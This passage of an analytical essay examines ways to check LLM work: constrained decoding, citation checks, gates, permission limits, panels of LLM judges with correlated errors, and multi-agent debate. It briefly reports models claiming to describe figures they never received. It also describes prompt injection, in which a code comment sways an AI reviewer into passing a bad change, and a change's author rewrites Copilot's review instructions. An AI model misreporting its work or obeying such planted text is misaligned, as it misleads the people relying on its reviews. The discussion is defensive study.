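Even the guarantee of form has exceptions. OpenAI's guarantee excludes refusals and replies that hit the length limit, and the enforcing software can have bugs. *DConstrain* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reports that XGrammar, one of the two tools Chavan used, accepted invalid text for 124 schemas. These came from an audit of schemas that DConstrain had rejected, so they were probably awkward, and a simple pass-or-fail schema should be safe.

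Constraints can also make the content worse. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), one large model's first-attempt accuracy fell from 92.5% to 35.0% under constrained decoding, while weaker models improved. *STAGE* (2026) reports that adding constraints to a model already trained for the format lowered the accuracy of its values by two points. Anyone who adds a schema to a reviewer should therefore remeasure the reviewer's error rate.

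### Citations that code looks up

A system can require a quotation for each claim and search the source for that quotation. If the search succeeds, the quoted words are in the source, but they may not support the claim.

In an example from *VReAct*, a model had to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The model correctly traced Esparza to Guadalajara in Mexico, but then settled on a navigator named Giovanni Battista Caviglia, and from him got to James Cook. Each name passed every check because it was of the right type and appeared in a paragraph the model had retrieved. The run eventually used up its budget without an answer.

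Another problem with reviews is that quotations support a "fail" verdict much better than a "pass". A reviewer that reports a contradiction can quote both sentences, but one that finds no faults has no particular passage to quote, because its verdict depends on there being none anywhere. A citation rule also can't flag an error that the review never mentions, and Alharbi's models missed most of the planted errors.

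### Fixed steps and stop conditions

Designers can also set the order of work in code. A program calls the model for each step, gives it the inputs for that step and decides what comes next. This guarantees that the review step runs before the merge, on the right version, and in a fresh session if the designer wants one. But the model can still complete the step without examining anything. Alharbi's models described figures they had never received during the review step.

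*VReAct* builds its design around such a program. It starts from the usual kind of agent, a model that calls tools in a loop and decides for itself when it has finished. The design borrows software engineering's V-model, which pairs each level of a specification with a test of matching scope. Here the levels are the original request, its breakdown into subtasks, and the single step. At each level, a deterministic check, or gate, runs first, and an LLM judge may follow. If either rejects the work, the controlling program sends it back to that level, and after a fixed number of rejections it ends the run.

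Because the budgets are finite, every run ends with either an answer that passed the checks or a refusal that includes the level that failed. This holds for any model, however bad, but an answer that passed the checks can still be wrong.

The pilot, published in September 2026, was very small. It consisted of 47 runs on five questions, each of which required four linked facts, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in every role. The researchers built the checks for the top and bottom levels and left out the middle one, which might have caught the Caviglia mistake. Two versions without checks answered nothing. They either hit a 12-step limit or, once the researchers had removed it, called the same tool until the provider cut them off. A version with gates and no planning stage answered eight questions out of ten and declined the other two. But its second pass reproduced the first exactly,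 so this is really four questions out of five, counted twice. (The researchers say the same about the version with a planner, which got one out of ten. Two identical passes can't add up to an odd number, so something in that account is off.)

Gates made eight of the nine corrections, and a judge made the other. A "correction" here means that a check rejected an answer and the model then gave a different one that the system accepted, whether or not the new answer was right. Gates rejected 24 answers and judges rejected three, and a third of each group's rejections led to a correction. Gates therefore made more corrections only because they rejected more answers. The judge's correction came from detecting that the model had returned a placeholder, which three lines of code could have caught.

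The researchers also acknowledge that the versions with gates had a separate rule against repeating an action, and that this rule alone may have prevented the endless loops.

The pilot's main limitation for our question is that no version gave a confident wrong answer, so it never tested whether gates would stop one. Larger models did give such answers in informal runs, and the judge rejected some that no gate had caught. The eight-to-one figure describes a weak model whose output was often malformed. Current reviewers write well-formed reports but miss things, so I would not expect the same ratio for them.

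Stop conditions can also affect how many errors get through. Suppose a generator keeps revising until its reviewer accepts, every version is wrong, and the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching each one. The chance that a wrong version passes within $n$ attempts is $1 - 0.8^n$, which is 20% for one attempt, 49% for three and 89% for ten. Real misses on similar versions would be correlated, so the growth would probably be slower. Limiting retries can still reduce the errors that get through, as well as save money, provided that the system refuses the work when it reaches the limit instead of accepting the last attempt.

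### Gates that only code can open

A gate blocks the next step until its condition is true, and the model can't bypass it by arguing. How much this guarantees depends on what the condition checks.

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, describe HAIMEDA, which helps a sworn expert in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. They leave to logic whatever logic can decide, meaning questions that a procedure can always settle with a correct yes or no. Before a model writes about the damage, for example, code evaluates this condition, in which ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

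$$(\text{type} \wedge \text{serial number} \wedge \text{category}) \vee (\text{category} \wedge \text{damage description} \wedge \text{party})$$

The gate stops the model from writing if neither set of inputs is complete. It can check that a serial number is present, but not that the number belongs to this device.

After the model writes a section, code compares the section's dates, numbers and identifiers with the source material. For free text, the system scores how close each statement is to the source in wording and meaning. Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each component 100 times, on real statements, invented ones and texts with information removed.

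| What HAIMEDA checks | Method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | logical rules | n/a | 100% |
| Dates, numbers, identifiers | pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

Pattern matching missed 17% of invented values. Code can compare two dates exactly, but it must first recognise a piece of text as a date or an identifier, and it can only do so for the patterns its developers thought of. The published results also don't include a false alarm rate, which matters because a checker that flagged every sentence would score 100% throughout the table.

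The logical rules took under 20 milliseconds, and checking the statements took 16.6 seconds per chapter. The expert timed three reports written with HAIMEDA and three without it. With HAIMEDA, total time fell by 30% and writing time halved, but the expert still had to review the reports, and the final review took twice as long. The test covered one expert and six reports and did not test the components separately, so we can't tell whether the warnings or the generated text caused the extra reviewing.

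A gate could try to test for correctness directly. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had LLMs write small Python checks, then searched for the set that best predicted whether answers had been labelled right or wrong. F1 scores ranged from 96.4 for one set of checks on function calls to 37.8 for one on code, measured on the same examples that guided the search. The first set's score fell to 74.3 on another model's answers. The checks return the same result every time, but their rules are still only guesses about what right answers look like.

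### Permissions on actions

Software gives its strongest guarantees about the effects a model can have. A reviewer without permission to merge can't merge, however bad its judgment. By default, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, leaves a comment that doesn't count towards the approvals a change needs. Administrators can now let its approvals count and restrict them to chosen parts of a project, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). A new commit cancels an earlier approval.

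These limits work no matter how well Copilot reviews, but they don't protect the review itself. According to GitHub, Copilot reads a project's custom review instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. The author of a change can therefore rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same change.

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, states the guarantee as a formula. Let $D$ be the set of capabilities an agent declares in advance, such as reading files and posting comments, and $\Pi(\tau)$ the set that appears in the record $\tau$ of a session. The aim is to prove that

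$$\Pi(\tau) \subseteq D$$

for every session, on the assumption that the model might attempt anything. Metere explicitly leaves the model itself out of the proof. A reviewer could satisfy the formula perfectly and post nothing but false comments.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also tracks where data came from. They designed it to defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a model that sees only the user's request writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter carries it out. Each value carries a label recording its sources and who may read it. Before any tool runs, a policy written in code checks the labels and allows or denies the call. Text in a hostile email can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change a value the plan uses.

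The guarantee leaves some gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, acknowledges that in its version untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan runs. It also accepts the criticism that the original interpreter can leave a value labelled as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition. *CONTINUITY* (2026) adds that such controls can't replace one another, because tracking where data came from doesn't by itself control every route by which the data can leave.

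The purpose of a review is to choose which branch the system takes. In the plan "if the reviewer returns 'pass', merge; otherwise, stop", the verdict picks the branch, but the reviewer has to read the submitted code, which is untrusted. If a comment in the code sways the reviewer, the system merges a bad change while still following its plan. A policy could forbid merges based on untrusted material, but then no review of a stranger's code could lead to a merge.

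### When limited harm is enough

The case for boundaries is strongest when people don't need the model to be right. If an assistant can only save draft emails, the worst it can do is write a bad draft. This is clear without measuring its error rate, and the limit still holds if the model is replaced or attacked, when an error rate measured on earlier work may no longer apply.

A review system produces verdicts, and a wrong verdict does harm when someone relies on it. Code can control only part of that reliance. It can deny Copilot permission to merge, but a developer may still merge a bad change because Copilot commented that it was ready. Wrong comments would be harmless if developers ignored them, but few people would pay for reviews that nobody uses.

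Code can limit a model by allowing it only to veto changes. If every change still needs the human approval it needed before, no change gets through that would have been stopped without the model. The extra check adds delay and false rejects. The guarantee depends on people reviewing as carefully as before, and they may not once they know a model is also checking. Sigloch and Benzmüller expected their expert's sign-off to guard against this kind of over-reliance, but they didn't test whether it did.

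A team can also let the model approve only work where mistakes are cheap. If 100 of 1,000 such changes are wrong and each error can cost at most 10 euros, the total loss can't exceed 1,000 euros even if the reviewer passes everything. With a limit that low, the reviewer's accuracy hardly matters, and the team might reasonably skip the review, as Vercel does for its low-risk changes. Review is most valuable where errors are expensive, but the limit on harm is weaker there. It is weaker still for a verdict on a scientific paper or a damaged medical device, because an editor or a court acts on the report, and permission settings can't limit what they do.

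## Votes among several models and the errors they share

Code can limit what happens after a wrong verdict, but the verdict still comes from the model. To get better verdicts, designers often ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. How much this helps depends largely on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting comes from a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a group that chooses between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that one voter's errors are unrelated to another's. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller ones, and a large enough group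 is almost certain to be right.

Take three judges who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right, or when exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority of five is right 94.2% of the time, and the majority of nine 98.0%. But if they always err on the same items, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge.

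It also matters that $p$ is above one half. If each judge has only a 40% chance of spotting some subtle kind of bug, a majority of three spots it only 35.2% of the time. A judge can easily be right 80% of the time overall and still fall below one half on hard items. If every judge finds the same items hard, their errors cluster there and the independence assumption fails, even though no judge has seen another's answer. (Judges who discuss a case before voting influence each other more directly.)

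Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that voter independence is "notoriously violated" and that assuming it leads to the theorem's misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. In their revised theorem, large crowds still do better than small groups but remain fallible.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before LLMs existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run in parallel, and the system takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 independently written versions. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, who edits the newsletter *The Embedded Muse*. The versions failed together often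 enough for Knight and Leveson to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describe the program versions as individually extremely reliable. But more than one version failed on the same input far more often than the researchers had expected, so having the programmers work separately evidently didn't make their errors independent.

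Supporters of the method disputed the result, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had limited their conclusion to the one problem the programmers solved, so the experiment doesn't show that extra versions are useless, only that working separately doesn't guarantee independent errors. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

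Cost had mostly confined N-version programming to safety-critical systems. Now that LLMs write code cheaply, people are trying it again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A panel of LLM judges relies on the same assumption, applied to verdicts instead of program outputs.

### The effective number of votes

Correlation between errors can be turned into a number of votes. Let $e_j$ be 1 when judge $j$ is wrong and 0 when it is right. Suppose that each $e_j$ has the same variance $v$, and that every pair of judges has the same error correlation $\varphi$. The share of the $k$ judges who are wrong on an item is the average of the $e_j$, and its variance is

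$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{k^2}\left[kv + k(k-1)\varphi v\right] = \frac{v}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\varphi\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the judges individually and the second from the pairs. For $n$ independent judges the variance would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

With $\varphi = 0$ this is $k$, and with $\varphi = 1$ it is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* borrows the formula from survey statistics, where it corrects for people in a sample who resemble each other. That study's average correlation was 0.391, so its nine judges were worth

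$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18$$

votes. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\varphi$, which is about 2.6 here. Five judges already give 1.96 votes, so the last four add only 0.22. A thousand judges with the same correlation would still be worth fewer than three.

The formula describes how much the share of wrong judges varies, which doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of items. In one case, they act as a single judge on 37.5% of items and independently on the rest, and the majority is right 86% of the time. In another case, A and B are both wrong on 10% of items, A and C on a different 10%, and B and C on a third 10%. The majority is wrong on 30% of items, which is worse than any single judge. Both cases have a correlation of 0.375 and an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 1.71. A low effective number is a good reason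 to distrust a panel, but finding the panel's accuracy requires measuring it.

### Nine judges and 1,000 items

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Guneet Kohli, Apple, May 2026) did measure it. The nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. One hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and their most common label counted as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses, and the correct answers are fixed.

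Kohli estimated how well independent judges would have done by simulating votes in which each judge kept its own error pattern but erred independently of the others. The simulation used separate error rates for items with high, moderate and low human agreement.

| Dataset | Best judge | Majority of nine | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
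| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The vote matched the best judge on MNLI and did worse than it everywhere else. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent.

The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. One unanimous verdict in eleven was therefore wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 if the judges' errors had been independent. When any judge dissented, the vote was right only 63.1% of the time. Agreement within a panel can therefore help separate safer verdicts from doubtful ones, even when the panel's majority is no more accurate than one good judge.

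Rewording the instructions, reordering the labels and sampling more randomly made little difference, leaving the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different developers didn't help much either. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different developers. Kohli also tried keeping only the best judge from each family. These seven judges were worth 1.93 votes, less than the average of 2.09 for seven judges from this panel, apparently because the best judges failed on the same hard items.

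More sophisticated ways of counting the votes helped little. One method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, without an answer key, and another uses the key to give accurate judges more weight. At best, these two closed about 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the independent prediction. A third method, which weights judges according to their correlations, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI, so a designer couldn't rely on it.

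### Is disagreeing with the human majority an error?

Many of these items are ambiguous. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. In 22 of them, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. On average, 35% had chosen the same answer as the panel, so it seems harsh to call that answer a mistake.

Ambiguity also raises the measured correlation. If people split 50 to 45 to 5 on an item, anyone who labels it has an even chance of missing the majority label, so "errors" accumulate on that item even without a shared blind spot. Kohli's human comparison gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Ten labels drawn at random from the human answers to each item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, which by the formula corresponds to correlations between 0.08 and 0.16. The draws for any given item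 are independent, so the whole loss comes from differences between items. The models' correlations on the same datasets were between 0.33 and 0.39, so ambiguity might account for between a fifth and a half of the models' correlation, depending on the dataset.

Ambiguous items explain only part of the judges' shared errors. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Of the four datasets, RewardBench had the lowest effective number of votes, even though its answers are fixed.

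*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested how well a panel reproduces the whole spread of human opinion, rather than just the majority label. Using 32 judges on the same three language datasets, the study compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close on average.

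For example, suppose that 60% of people choose "follows", 30% "neither" and 10% "contradicts". Estimating these shares from the answers of $m$ random people gives an expected squared error of $(1 - 0.6^2 - 0.3^2 - 0.1^2)/m = 0.54/m$. A panel that unanimously answers "follows" has a squared error of $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$. By this measure, the panel is only as accurate as $0.54/0.26 \approx 2.1$ random people, even though its answer matches the majority label.

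By this measure, the 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people. Measured against the majority label, they were worth about two votes. Li and colleagues also calculated a third figure, between 4.2 and 6.5, which measures how varied the judges' departures from human opinion are, but not whether averaging brings the panel closer to that opinion. The lower figures are therefore more useful for judging how good the panel's average answer is. On a separate set of online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, a different panel of 32 was worth about 1.5 people.

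How much this matters depends on the work under review. Whether a shop charges for shipping on a 50-euro order has a definite answer, so a judge's wrong answer can't be defended as a reasonable minority view. Whether an essay is persuasive is closer to the ambiguous items, for which the majority label is a debatable standard.

### Accurate models can share more errors

Kohli's panel included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and by October 2026 newer models had overtaken the whole panel. But two studies from 2025 found that models became less independent as they improved, so using newer models may not solve the problem of shared errors.

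In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the second, which had more options per question, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

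This measure is most relevant to votes with several options, where a majority of wrong votes can still lose if they are split among different wrong answers. An accept-or-reject verdict has only one wrong answer, so judges that err on the same item always agree. For these verdicts, the important measure is how often judges err on the same item.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement reveals little. Their measure is

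$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed probability that two models give the same answer and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Zero means no more agreement than chance. Across 130 models, $\kappa_p$ between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

Part of that rise may come from mistakes in the tests. As models improve, the questions they still "fail" probably include a growing share with wrong official answers, and good models would agree on those. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the rise, though faulty answer keys still might explain part of it.

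Shared errors also affect how a judge scores other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The judge gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

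Newer models did no better in two studies from autumn 2026. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and some much older ones, answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. Fifteen independent voters with the group's average accuracy would have reached about 98%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

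At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right $1 - 0.75^{15}$ of the time, which is 98.7%. The figure therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the collective "knows" the answer but that voting can't recover it. A right answer somewhere in the group is of little use without a way to pick it out. Flaws in the test also caused some of the shared failures. A few questions referred to a document that the models hadn't been given, and one had a misprinted option.

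These models were answering questions, not reviewing work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested models as judges. Three inexpensive current models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, on nine datasets with human ratings. So did two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

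The three LLMs repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors, despite the difference in design. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets with graded scales, 84 in all, and checked the three LLMs' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated almost as many of Jev's errors (94.8%). No jury of these judges was reliably more accurate than its best member.

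Ambiguity is also a factor. Among texts rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, all the judges would miss the same convention, just as 27 programmers might all misread one sentence in a specification, and their vote would be wrong. The remedy would be better criteria rather than different judges.

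There is less evidence from actual review work. In Song's planted-error experiment, Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses had a correlation of about 0.31, which would make two such reviewers equivalent to 1.5 independent votes.

### The average judge or the best judge

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) helped make panels popular. At the time, most evaluators used a single large model, usually GPT-4. On six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel was also less biased towards output from its judges' own model families, presumably because no single family controlled the vote.

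This is compatible with Kohli's results, because the value of a panel depends on what it replaces. Kohli's nine judges were right on 67.5% of MNLI items on average, and the vote beat that average by 4.5 points but only tied with the best judge. On Colombian law, the average model was right 74.6% of the time. The vote was almost ten points better than that and beat 11 of the 15 models, but it was six points worse than the best. Voting cancels some of the errors that judges don't share, so it beats a typical member. But it also counts the weakest judge's vote as much as the strongest's, and when errors are correlated, the weak judges often outvote the strong one with the same wrong answer. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's MNLI panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

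A team needs labelled examples that resemble its own work to identify the best judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, with 84.2%, but on MNLI, nominally the same task, it scored 68.3%, below the panel's 72.0%. A panel is reasonable protection against choosing the wrong judge for a team that has no labels or whose work keeps changing. A team with a few hundred good labels would probably do better to find its strongest judge, and it could use the same labels to check whether a vote improves the results.

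### Choosing the members and the rule

The most accurate models don't necessarily make the best panel, because they may all be good at the same things. Li and colleagues tried every possible panel of five and of seven judges from a pool of 32 models, on four datasets. In all eight cases, replacing one or two members of the panel of top scorers could make it both more accurate and more varied in its errors. The models removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. Even when the researchers chose the replacements for accuracy alone, the gain was only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. They selected and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items might be smaller.

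Another arrangement is a cascade, in which a cheap judge answers every item and a more expensive judge takes the ones where the first is unsure. Rao and Callison-Burch reconstructed cascades from verdicts they had recorded. The cascades usually saved money, but with the inexpensive LLMs as the second judge, they gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the threshold tuned on the test items. A cascade keeps the first judge's confident verdicts, and the second judge would have repeated most of the errors among them.

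Designers can also change how many votes are needed to accept an output. The table below returns to the example of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and uses three reviewers that each pass 20% of the wrong outputs and reject 5% of the correct ones. In the correlated rows, the reviewers give a single shared verdict on 39% of outputs and decide separately on the rest.

| Accept if | Reviewers' errors | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
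|---|---|---|---|
| one reviewer accepts | n/a | 20 | 45 |
| two of three accept | independent | 10 | 7 |
| two of three accept | correlated | 14 | 22 |
| all three accept | independent | 0.8 | 128 |
| all three accept | correlated | 8 | 96 |

The majority rule still beats a single reviewer on both counts when errors are correlated, because these three reviewers are equally good. The unanimity rule depends much more on errors being independent. A designer who multiplied the three miss rates would expect this rule to accept 0.8 wrong outputs, but it would accept 8.

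*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies unanimous juries for database queries written by LLMs. The researchers execute each query to establish whether it is right, then report how the juries' acceptance decisions change as the number of judges grows, so their results don't rely on that multiplication.

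## Debate in which models exchange answers and then vote

In exchange debate, the models read one another's answers and may revise their own before they vote. This gives a model a chance to correct a mistake, which a vote on the original answers does not. The group's vote decides the outcome, whereas in critic debate a separate judge does.

### Answer, read, revise, vote

Several copies of a model, usually called agents, first answer a question independently. In the next round, each agent receives the question again with its own last answer and its peers' answers and reasoning. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses a prompt that instructs each agent to treat these opinions as "additional advice" and revise its answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer wins. Five agents and two rounds of revision take 15 model calls, compared with five for a plain vote, and the later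 calls require more computation because their prompts are longer.

Suppose the online shop's code tests `total > 50` when orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free. Two of three reviewers approve the change, and the third objects that 50 is not greater than 50. With a simple vote, the bug gets through. In a debate, one of the other two might read the objection, check the code with a total of 50 and change its verdict. But the third reviewer might also see two confident approvals and withdraw its correct objection. Debate helps if the first outcome is more common than the second.

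Du and colleagues proposed the procedure in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, and early papers reported consistent gains over voting alone. Some of those gains may have come from how software extracted the final answers from the models' text. Choi and colleagues scored the same kind of debate on grade-school math problems in two ways. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate scored 75.3% and voting alone scored 67.0%. When the prompt asked for the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting alone scored 94.0%.

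### Belief as a set of counts

Choi and colleagues also explain mathematically why debate might not help. They represent an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer, and the agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. An agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one is right with probability 0.6. For each answer it hears from another agent, it adds one to that answer's count.

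Suppose this agent hears five answers, each right with probability 0.6. (In the model, its own previous answer is one of the five.) On average three are right and two are wrong, so the counts become 6 and 4, and the belief is still 0.6. In general, if the agent starts with $a$ counts for the right answer out of a total of $S$, so that $p = a/S$, and hears $n$ answers, its expected new belief is

$$\frac{a + np}{S + n} = \frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p$$

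The belief can still change in a particular debate. It rises to 0.8 if all five answers are right and falls to 0.3 if all five are wrong. This process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value.

Debate can change the accuracy of the final vote even when the average belief stays constant. Five independent agents, each with a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer, produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. If they first exchange answers once, update their counts and answer again, the figure falls to 66.7%. This small drop occurs because all five agents have heard the same answers, so if most of the first answers happen to be wrong, every agent becomes more likely to answer wrongly.

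The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears. This holds if the agents are identical and everyone hears everyone.
- Every answer counts equally, however sure its author is.
- The reasoning behind an answer has no effect beyond the answer itself, and the agent learns nothing by thinking about the question again.
- The possible answers form a fixed list.

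The theorem depends mainly on the third assumption, because an agent that only counts answers can't benefit from a good argument. It therefore describes what debate does if arguments have no influence, and only experiments can show whether real models behave that way. Choi and colleagues overstate the result when they write that they have formally proved that essentially all of the gain comes from the vote.

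### Debate against a plain vote

The experiment used five agents and seven benchmarks of 100 to 300 questions each. It compared three arrangements: every agent reads all the others' answers, each agent reads only some of them, or a central agent combines them. Each arrangement ran for two, three and five rounds. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in the best-scoring debate, where every agent read all the others' answers for two rounds.

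| Benchmark | One agent | Debate | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% |
| Grade-school math | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| Choosing a sentence's continuation | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Choosing the reply people preferred | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
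| Average | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |

The vote's whole lead in the average comes from the arithmetic benchmark. Without it, debate is slightly ahead, averaging 73.4% against 73.2%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote had a broader advantage, leading on six of the seven benchmarks and averaging 72.4% against 69.9% for the best debate. Longer debates mostly did worse. For Qwen, going from two rounds to five lowered the average from 73.8% to 70.5%.

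Larger models gave similar results. On grade-school math, Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with its best debate. Debate among three GPT-4 agents scored within two points of their vote on all four benchmarks tested. In medicine, debate beat the vote by 84.2% to 82.4% when agents were given different professional roles, but the difference was five questions.

The evidence for the martingale is weaker than the evidence for the vote. Choi and colleagues show that the average agent's accuracy stays roughly flat between rounds. But their first reported round apparently comes after an exchange, because the average Qwen agent scored only 54.0% on arithmetic in it, while an agent working alone scored 81.4%. If so, the reported rounds omit a 27-point drop that the theory doesn't predict. Accuracy on formal logic also fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over the five rounds.

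They then tried to improve the debate. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, each agent adopted the majority answer with 30% probability. Debate improved as it became more like voting, but the best of these versions averaged about 76.3%, still a little below the plain vote. Freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct raised the average above 82%, but this requires the answer key, as the early self-correction experiments did.

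### Agents that can weigh an argument

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, drop the assumption that agents only count. In their version, an agent also adds counts of its own after examining the arguments. Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 hears five answers as before, and then adds five more counts from its own assessment. If four of those go to the right answer, its expected belief is $(3+3+4)/15 = 0.67$. If three do, it remains at 0.6, and if only two do, because a bad argument has taken the agent in, it falls to 0.53. When an agent adds $m$ such counts, of which $r$ go to the right answer on average, its expected belief changes by

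$$\frac{r - mp}{S + n + m}$$

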